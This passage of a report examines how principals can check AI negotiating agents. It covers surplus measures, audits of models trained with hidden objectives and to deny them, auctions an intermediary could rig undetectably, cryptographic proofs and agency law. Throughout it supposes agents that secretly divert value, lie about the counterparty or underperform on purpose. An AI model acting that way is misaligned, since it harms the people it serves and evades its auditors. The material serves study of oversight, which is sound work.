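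The benchmark's loyalty check would not catch offer Y, because Ana gains from it, but Liu's measure of surplus would. It scores an agreement from 0, at the principal's limit, to 1, for the best result a faithful agent could reach. Liu can calculate that best result because the counterparty follows fixed rules. If X is the best Ana could get, then Y gives her 1 of a possible 5 and scores 0.2. Fourteen of the 17 models averaged less than that, counting failed negotiations as 0. A skilled agent that secretly gave Ana offer Y every time would therefore have served her better than most of these models and ranked near the top in a comparison of results.

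The benchmark's counterparty fully exploits any limit a model reveals, which makes it harsher than most AI bargainers and lowers the models' scores. None of the 17 models was a leading commercial one, so the best current agents may do better.

### Value created and value given away

Knowing where Ana's missing gain went would narrow down the explanations. Liang and Xu help by separately measuring how much of the best possible surplus the two sides created in their supply-contract negotiations and how they divided it.

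Offer X gives Ana and Ben a combined 10, the most possible. Offer Y gives Ana 1 and Ben 2, which is 30% of that total. Of the missing 7, the marketplace gets 3 and nobody gets the other 4. Offer W also gives Ana 1, but it gives Ben 9, so their total is still 10. A low total, as in Y, suggests that the agent missed a better deal or steered value to an outsider. A high total with a small share for Ana, as in W, suggests that the agent gave too much to Ben.

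Liang and Xu found that the strongest model from each of the three companies created 98.9% of the best possible surplus on average, compared with 96.4% for the middle group and 91.0% for the weakest. These figures exclude the cost of delay, which was considerable because the models needed about three rounds of offers where theory predicts one or two.

Hidden diversion should therefore be easier to notice in a strong agent than in a weak one. If an agent from the strongest group diverted 5% of the surplus to an outsider, its average loss would rise from about 1% to about 6%, which would look odd in a test where the auditor knew the best possible total. Losses among the weakest models ranged from about 1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 15% for GPT-4o-mini, so a 6% loss would not stand out among them.

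The division of the surplus is a much less reliable sign. When Liang and Xu paired models from different companies, swapping which company's model was the seller shifted the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Google's strongest model took 67% of the surplus as a buyer but 48% as a seller. Restricting two copies of GPT-5-mini to exchanging only numbers raised the buyer's share from 41.9% to 51.3%. If an agent secretly gave Ben an extra ten points of the surplus, the change would be well within the range of these shifts.

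The principal's own settings can also make a loyal agent look disloyal. Liang and Xu gave each agent a number for how patient to be, and point out that this number need not match how much delay costs the firm. A firm that sets its agent to act impatiently may get poor terms even though the agent is following instructions faithfully. Before blaming the agent, the firm could rerun the negotiation with a different patience setting and see whether the terms improve.

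### Auditing models that hide something

Auditors can examine the agent itself as well as its deals. To practise, researchers train models to have a hidden objective and test whether auditors can find it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered that the model was secretly pursuing high scores from a flawed reward system. In another 2025 exercise, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could see only the models' inputs and outputs failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming.

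Human teams can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, on a larger set of models. They trained each version of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions and a bias towards self-promotion. They taught each behaviour to some models through example conversations and to others through documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. This produced 56 models.

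The investigator could always chat with the model it was examining, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated each investigation 16 times.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a tool that has the model continue many varied pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
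| Chat, and a tool that has the model write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a tool that supplies many different openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and summaries from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a helper model to produce a wide variety of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. It often didn't use the techniques at all. In two-thirds of investigations with plain-text continuation, for instance, it never called the tool.

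Having a model write the user's messages was especially good at exposing favouritism. The models that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback seemed normal to everyone else, and the investigator rarely found the bias through chat. When it had the models write as the user, they wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the models treated people from different companies. It identified the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the versions with weaker training against confession. An agent trained to favour one seller might reveal that seller's name in the same way.

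Tools for inspecting the models' internals helped less. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three or four points. Trying to make the models more honest did the most harm, because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to follow false leads.

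The investigator's success depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against confession. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confession, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. An agent that learned a bias from thousands of rewarded negotiations would probably be more like the hardest group, since it would have learned by doing rather than by reading about itself.

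The experiment is a poor guide to how well an audit of a negotiating agent would work. Every model had something to find, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would accuse a loyal one. The investigator also had ten guesses, while a principal deciding whether to dismiss an agent needs one answer. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training like theirs may leave clearer traces than a goal that develops gradually. But the investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might find more.

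An auditor of a negotiating agent would have some advantages over Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator. That investigator often saw relevant evidence without working out what it meant, because the behaviour could have been almost anything. The auditor can ask more narrowly who gains from the offers the agent prefers, and can list the likely candidates: the developer, the operator, a marketplace, a particular seller. The auditor can also test choices like those between X, Y and Z directly, without needing the agent to confess.

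Access is the greater obstacle. Ana can chat with her agent and look at its deals, but consumer apps don't usually let her make the model continue plain text or write her side of the conversation, and they don't show her its internal activity. The company that runs the agent may be able to do all of this, but in the shopping example it also profits from the bias, so Ana would want someone else to do the audit.

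## Ways to make the agent's claim checkable

An outside audit is only one way to check an agent. Ana could also insist that Ben have his own agent, keep a veto for herself, or make someone liable for false claims. Each remedy helps with some of her three questions but not others.

| Remedy | Does the offer serve Ana? | Does it serve Ben? | Is the report about Ben true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate agent for each side | Helps | Helps | Helps a little |
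| Consent from both, who otherwise keep the old deal | Prevents a known loss | Prevents a known loss | No help |
| A veto window for Ana | Prevents a known loss | No help | No help |
| Random audits | Helps | Helps if the auditor knows his values | Helps if the auditor knows his values |
| Disclosure of commissions and ties | Warns of bias | No help | Warns of bias |
| Reputation | Helps a little | Helps if Ben's ratings count | Rarely helps |
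| Liability for harm to Ben | No help | Helps if he can prove the harm | Helps with claims he hears about |

### An agent for each side, and a deal both can refuse

If Ben has his own agent, it compares each offer with what he wants, so Ana doesn't have to rely as much on her agent's account of him. She still has to consider how often Ben's agent accepts bad deals by mistake.

Two loyal agents can also leave both sides worse off than necessary. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz invent a case in which two firms choose agents to bargain over a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second firm can add a tool that strengthens its bargaining position by looking up market prices. The first firm earns more with the cheap model, and the second with the cheap model and the tool, whatever the other firm does. They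 therefore make those choices and earn 3.90 each. With expensive models and no tool, the first would have earned 3.91 and the second 4.23.

A platform could ban the tool. The firms would then earn 4.62 and 3.85. Their total would rise from 7.80 to 8.47, but the ban would not be a Pareto improvement because the second firm would earn 0.05 less.

The right to keep an earlier deal, as in Raiffa's post-settlement settlement, protects what each side already has, but it doesn't make the agent's report true. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko describe a pessimistic view in which Raiffa's procedure is just another negotiation with better fallbacks, and some research suggests that a better fallback can make people less willing to share information.

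An agent that handles both stages could exploit the procedure if it earns a fee for improvements. It could first arrange a trade of six reds for five greens, for a combined gain of 4.40, and only then propose the ten-for-ten swap, for a combined gain of 8.00. Both sides would accept, and the agent would earn a fee on the 3.60 it had held back. Using a different intermediary for the second stage would remove this incentive.

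### Vetoes by people and by programs

The veto window that Zhu and colleagues suggest would let Ana check her own gain but not Ben's. Reviewers also tend to weaken good offers along with bad ones. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) add in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that approving every action defeats much of the purpose of having an agent.

One proposal is to let a program do the checking. In the example given, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to be rated at least 7 out of 10 by an AI model that both sides chose in advance. The agent can act only through the checking program, called the Airlock. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract, and the Airlock checks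 the proof.

The agency's agent first tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. Belvedere has no rating, so the proof fails. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again, but the Airlock has recorded the first answer and returns the same 5. The Airlock thus stops the booking without having to detect the commission, and the agent books Hotel Aurora, which is rated 8.

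The contract would have let the agent book a hotel rated 7 that paid a commission, even if a better one was available at the same price. Offer Y would also pass if Ana's contract required only that she gain. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement can't fix a contract with the wrong terms. A clause requiring Ben to gain would also depend on the values someone had entered for him.

### Audits and reputation

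Random audits can catch an agent that often skews deals, but after a real deal the auditor would have to ask Ben for his values.

Ben may be more frank once he has nothing left to bargain over. *Redesigning Disclosure Norms for AI-Mediated Commercial Negotiations* (Pelled and Naftali Ben-Zion, 2026) proposes an AI intermediary that would keep some information confidential and reveal other information only when a deal goes through. Ana could then compare what her agent had told her with what Ben had told the intermediary. But if Ben expected to trade with her again, he would still have a reason to understate his gain.

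An agent's reputation depends on what its customers can see. Ana can rate her agent on how much she gained, but she doesn't know about offer X, and the agent's operator may never ask Ben for a rating. In Erlei and Meub's markets, AI buyers kept returning to cheap sellers who had cheated them.

An AI agent's reputation can also go out of date suddenly, because its operator can replace the underlying model without changing the product's name. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, found that two Llama models followed very different bidding strategies in the same auction. They warn that a company could change how its agents negotiate by upgrading the model, possibly without anyone noticing.

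### Liability for harm to the counterparty

Liability led every consumer to take part in Erlei and Meub's single-round markets. In those markets, anyone could tell whether a treatment had worked, but only Ben knows whether he gained from a trade.

Suppose Ana must compensate Ben for any loss. Her agent estimates an 80% chance that he prefers green and would lose 0.70, so she expects to pay 0.56. That leaves her with an expected gain of 0.44, and Ben can't lose. But if Ben prefers red and gains 3.40, he can still claim to prefer green and collect 0.70, because Ana can't prove otherwise.

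Liability for false statements is easier to apply. A court can find out whether the collector existed without knowing what a red chip is worth to Ben. Such liability wouldn't help him if the agent had told him only selected truths, or if it had told the lie to Ana and he never heard it.

Damages must also be large enough to make lying unprofitable on average. If a lie earns the agent's operator $3 and victims can prove one lie in ten, damages must exceed $30. In general, they must exceed the gain from the lie divided by the chance of having to pay. Compensation that covers only the victim's loss will often be less than that.

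### Disclosure, and what it can't reveal

If Ana knows that a marketplace pays her agent's operator, she knows which offers to question. But nobody can disclose a bias that training produced by accident, and even an accurate disclosure doesn't always prevent cheating.

*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) gives the example of a middleman on a 10% commission. The seller names a price, the middleman is supposed to pass it on, and the buyer accepts or refuses. Suppose Ana asks $100 for her bicycle. If the middleman tells Ben $100 and he accepts, the middleman earns $10. If the middleman tells Ben $120 and he still accepts, the middleman can also keep the extra $20. Ana sees a sale at her price and Ben sees a price he was willing to pay, so neither has a reason to complain, but they could expose the middleman by comparing receipts.

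Akbarpour and Li call a departure from the rules a safe deviation if everything each participant sees has an "innocent explanation", meaning it could also have happened under the rules. A mechanism is *credible* if the intermediary does at least as well by following the rules as by any safe deviation. Participants can then trust the intermediary without assuming it is honest, as long as they know its objective.

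### A worked auction

Suppose Ana's agent auctions her bicycle to two bidders and messages each one privately. The most each bidder would pay is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100, and Ana has no other use for the bicycle.

In a sealed second-price auction with two bidders, the higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid. Bidders can safely bid their true values, because a bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. If the bids are $90 and $60, the winner should pay $60. But the agent can tell the winner that the other bid was $89 and charge her that amount. She sees only her own bid and the price, so she can't tell that the agent has overcharged her by $29.

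A first-price auction prevents this because the winner pays her own bid, which she knows. But bidders then have to work out how far below their values to bid. In this example, theory predicts they will bid about half their values.

In an ascending auction with two bidders, the agent raises the price until one drops out. Suppose bidding for a bicycle starts at $50 and one bidder drops out at $60. The agent should sell to the other bidder at $60, but it could pretend that the first is still competing and keep raising the price. The remaining bidder's value for the bicycle is equally likely to be anything from $60 to $100. If the price goes above her value, she drops out too and the bicycle goes unsold.

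| Price the agent pushes for | Chance that she stays in | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $60 (honest) | 100% | $60.00 |
| $70 | 75% | $52.50 |
| $80 | 50% | $40.00 |

Cheating loses money, so the bidders can trust the agent to stop at $60. This depends on the starting price. If bidding had started at zero and the first bidder had dropped out at $20, selling honestly would bring in $20, while pushing on to $50 would succeed 62.5% of the time and bring in $31.25 on average. Starting at $50, the price that maximises revenue here, removes this incentive to cheat.

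Akbarpour and Li prove that the same trade-off arises more generally. When only winners pay and bidders' values follow the same well-behaved distribution, a revenue-maximising auction can have any two of three properties, but not all three. It can be sealed-bid, safe for honest bidders or credible.

The result depends on participants knowing what the intermediary wants. Cheating in the ascending auction doesn't benefit an agent that wants revenue, but it might benefit one that secretly wants a particular bidder to win. Ana's agent will also usually know something about her position that the bidders don't. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) show in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* that when the seller has private information about her own costs, even the best first-price auction is no longer credible, although an ascending auction can be.

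### How people behave when they can rig an auction

In *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, Dianat and Freer (2021) tested how human sellers use the chance to cheat. In the main condition, 48 sellers each ran ten auctions with two bidders. The instructions explained the second-price rule, but sellers saw both bids and could charge the winner any price up to her own bid.

Forty-five of the 48 sellers overcharged at least once, and 23 did so every time. On average, sellers took 60% of the gap between the two bids. Bidders partly anticipated this and bid about 83% of their values, compared with 101% when sellers could not break the rule and 74% in a first-price auction.

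Most sellers still held back somewhat. When Dianat and Freer left the rule out of the instructions, sellers took another 27 percentage points of the gap, so merely stating the rule had restrained them. In a separate test that paid sellers to misreport a number, 43 of the 48 told the truth, but those 43 still took about 57% of the gap in the auctions. Testing whether an AI agent tells direct lies could be just as poor a guide to how it would run an auction.

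### What a cryptographic proof can add

Cryptography can make some kinds of cheating impossible or unprofitable. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) gives the example of a seller who waits for a $10 bid and then invents a rival who bid $9. To prevent this, every bidder can first publish a *commitment*, a coded version of the bid that hides the amount but stops the bidder from changing it. The bidders then reveal their amounts. The seller would have to commit to any fake bid before seeing the real ones. The seller could still enter many fake bids and reveal only the most useful one, but this can be discouraged by requiring deposits that bidders lose if they don't reveal their bids. Under suitable assumptions about bidders' values, an auction of this kind can be credible, safe for honest bidders and revenue-maximising in only two rounds.

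A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, explain its use with a story about Goethe, who wanted to find out how much a publisher would pay for a poem. Goethe gave his lawyer a secret minimum price. If the publisher offered at least that much, he would pay only the minimum, so he had no reason to understate what the poem was worth to him. But the lawyer leaked the minimum to the publisher, who could then offer exactly that.

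Canetti and colleagues' method does the lawyer's job without a lawyer. Suppose Ana will sell her bicycle to Ben for at least $80.

1. Her agent sends Ben a coded message that fixes the $80 minimum without revealing it. The message also contains a proof that the rule gives him no reason to understate his value.
2. Ben reports that he would pay up to $100.
3. The agent announces a sale at $80 and proves that this result follows from the rule it fixed in step 1. If Ben had reported $70, it would have proved only that the minimum was higher.

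The agent can't raise the minimum to $99 after hearing Ben's answer. But the proof shows only that the agent applied the rule correctly to the value he reported. If Ben said $100 because the agent had told him about a collector who didn't exist, every step would still pass.

The same gap appears in faster systems, such as the one Gopalakrishna (2026) built for *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, in which a trading agent proves that a client's order is below a limit without revealing its size. The proof took 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1.0 to check. It covers the number the agent committed to, which may differ from the number in the firm's records. Gopalakrishna suggests having the source of the records sign the commitment, or using secure hardware to certify which program read the number. A bank could sign a statement of Ben's balance, but no record exists of what a red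 chip is worth to him.

Developers could also try to prove facts about the agent itself. According to *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), proving a full run of a fairly small model (seven billion parameters) takes about 120 seconds. The paper's own method is to run the model again and prove only that the two outputs match closely enough, which takes under a second. Either kind of proof could help to show that the operator used the model it had declared, but a model with a hidden objective would pass both. Similarly, according to *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a proof can show that a message meets encoded constraints, but not that what the model wrote is correct.

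### Checking the messages between agents

Albayaydh and Zhao built a program that sits between two negotiating agents and checks every message against the rules of the negotiation. Messages that break a rule, such as an offer made after the deadline, go back to the sender. The program also flags suspicious moves, such as an offer that is worse for its sender than the previous one.

They tested it on two Llama models, with 30 trials per condition. Two agents divided two goods, with 100 units of each, and each agent valued a different good twice as much as the other good. Giving each agent all of its preferred good produces a total value of 400, while splitting everything evenly produces 300, or 75% of the best result. When agents used a fixed message format, all their negotiations ended in agreement, with or without the checks, but the agreements reached only 76% to 84% of the best total,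 little better than an even split.

Albayaydh and Zhao claim that the main benefit of the checks was more consistent results. The standard deviation of the smaller model's results fell from 0.152 to 0.083, a clear improvement. For the larger model it fell only from 0.066 to 0.058, which could easily be chance.

The auction experiment is more informative about audits. Three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90 and bid in a second-price auction, so each should have bid its true value. With both models, the agent that valued the item most won in all 30 trials. The larger model's winning bid was 90 every time, but the smaller model's ranged from 75 to 100 and was 90 only once.

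An auditor who checked only who won would have given both models a perfect score. The smaller model's errors did no harm because the next bid was far lower. A bid of 75 would have lost to a rival's bid of 80, and the bidder would have missed a gain of 10. A bid of 100 would have beaten a rival's bid of 95, but at a loss of 5.

Checking that a message such as "Ben prefers red" has the right format and arrived at the right time can't establish whether the claim is true.

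### How much the agents should know

If agents knew each other's values, they could check for themselves whether an offer benefited both sides. *Who Should Know What?*, a study from November 2026, tested whether this knowledge helps. It covered ten models, and in most tests copies of the same model bargained with each other. Each agent knew its own values and was told the other side's values exactly, roughly or not at all.

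In the trading game, two agents swapped two kinds of goods and could send eight messages in total. The rough indication was which good the other agent preferred. Each model played 90 different markets at each level of information. In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each named one price, and the rough indication was the ranking of buyers by value and of sellers by cost.

| Share of the greatest possible gain | With rankings | With exact values |
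|---|---|---|
| Trading: GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trading: GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trading: Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Trading: GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Auction: Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction: Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Exact values helped models that had been missing good trades, but models that already found them often used the extra information to demand more. In trading markets where the second agent had more room to make such demands, exact values with GPT-6 Sol raised that agent's gain by 11.1 percentage points of the possible total and cut the other agent's gain by 22.5. In the auctions, sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less, so some buyers and sellers failed to agree on trades that would have benefited both.

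In a third game, a buyer and a seller haggled over one item. The rough indication was whether any price would suit both. With four messages, exact values raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93.3%, but the deals became much less even. On a scale where an equal split scores 1, their score fell from 0.84 to 0.24, about the score of a 94–6 split.

Ana may only need to know which color Ben prefers to check that her agent's offer benefits him. If Ben values a red chip more than a green one, then six reds are worth more to him than five greens, whatever the exact values. One true answer from him would settle the matter without revealing how many greens he would give up. If he prefers green, the ranking isn't enough, because he would still gain if the two values were close.

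The researchers also tested a mediator, a third copy of the model told to maximise the two agents' total gain. It proposed one trade, which each agent privately accepted or refused. When the mediator had the agents' exact values, it came close to the greatest possible total. When it had only their rankings, or no information about their preferences, the agents did better by negotiating directly. These results favour giving exact values to a mediator and keeping them from the negotiators. However, the researchers gave the mediator true values, whereas real people might exaggerate theirs to get a better proposal.

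Rankings also become less useful as deals get more complicated. With ten kinds of goods to trade, exact values produced larger gains than rankings for nine of the ten models.

### What agency law requires

*Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from the American Law Institute's usual summary of US agency law, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under her control. Both must be persons, so an AI system can't owe fiduciary duties itself. The company that runs it may owe them, depending on what the company has agreed to do for its users.

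Under the Restatement, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, protect her confidential information and tell her facts she would want to know. It may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with her deals unless she consents. Her consent counts only if the agent has dealt fairly and disclosed the important facts, and only for a specific act or a type of act she could reasonably expect. A statement in the terms of service that the company "may receive payments from partners" might therefore be too vague to excuse offer Y.

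These duties help with Ana's first question much more than with her second. The agent owes Ben no loyalty, though ordinary fraud law still protects him from lies.

An agent that acts for both of them is a dual agent. According to Stimmel Law, a California firm, dual agency is lawful only with the informed and voluntary consent of both buyer and seller. The Restatement also requires a dual agent to deal fairly with each side and to tell each side any facts that would reasonably affect its judgement, unless that side already knows them or doesn't want to know. Ben's lowest price would affect Ana's judgement. So before an AI intermediary keeps such secrets, as Yang and Nyarko's did, both sides should agree that it will withhold some facts from them.

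### The dispute over digital fiduciaries

The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed that digital companies should owe fiduciary duties to their users. According to *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020), the idea had support from both US parties and appeared in proposed privacy laws.

Khan and Pozen (2019) object in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* that a company can't be loyal to its users while its directors owe loyalty to shareholders who profit from exploiting those users. They also fear that calling platforms fiduciaries would make people complacent about platforms' power and distract them from stronger regulation. Andrew Tuch replied in 2021 that fiduciary law often covers people who owe duties to several parties, and that Khan and Pozen confuse a company's duties with those of its managers. In his view,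 the company could owe loyalty to Ana while its directors owed loyalty to the company.

Tuch's reply shows that the duties can coexist in law, but it doesn't remove the financial temptation. An operator paid through subscriptions has less reason to betray Ana than one paid through sellers' commissions. Yang and Nyarko argue that the objection is also weaker for an intermediary that serves two people in a single deal and doesn't make money from their information.

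Even a clear duty of loyalty would be hard for Ana to enforce. If she receives offer Y and never learns about X, she has no reason to sue. The duty would be more useful if it came with a right to see the agent's logs, or if a regulator could run the audits for her.

### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

The EU's AI Act protects Ben as well as Ana, but only from serious harm. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI practices that meet all of these conditions:

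- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.

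The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Since 2 August 2025, breaking it can bring a fine of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The Act sets no minimum sum for significant harm. Its preamble refers to sufficiently important effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. According to the preamble, a company can break the ban without intending harm.

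The story about the collector falls outside the ban because Ben gained 3.40. The selected truths cost him 0.70, far too little for the ban to apply, though the same trick in a house sale might cause enough harm. The ban also covers harm to "another person", so it could apply if an agent deceived Ana into a deal that ruined Ben.

A regulator might argue that many small losses add up to significant harm to a group, but other consumer law is more useful for most everyday bargains. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids businesses from misleading consumers in ways likely to change what they buy, and it doesn't require significant harm. It would cover a shop's agent that invented a deadline for Ben, but not Ana's agent if she is a private person selling her own chips.
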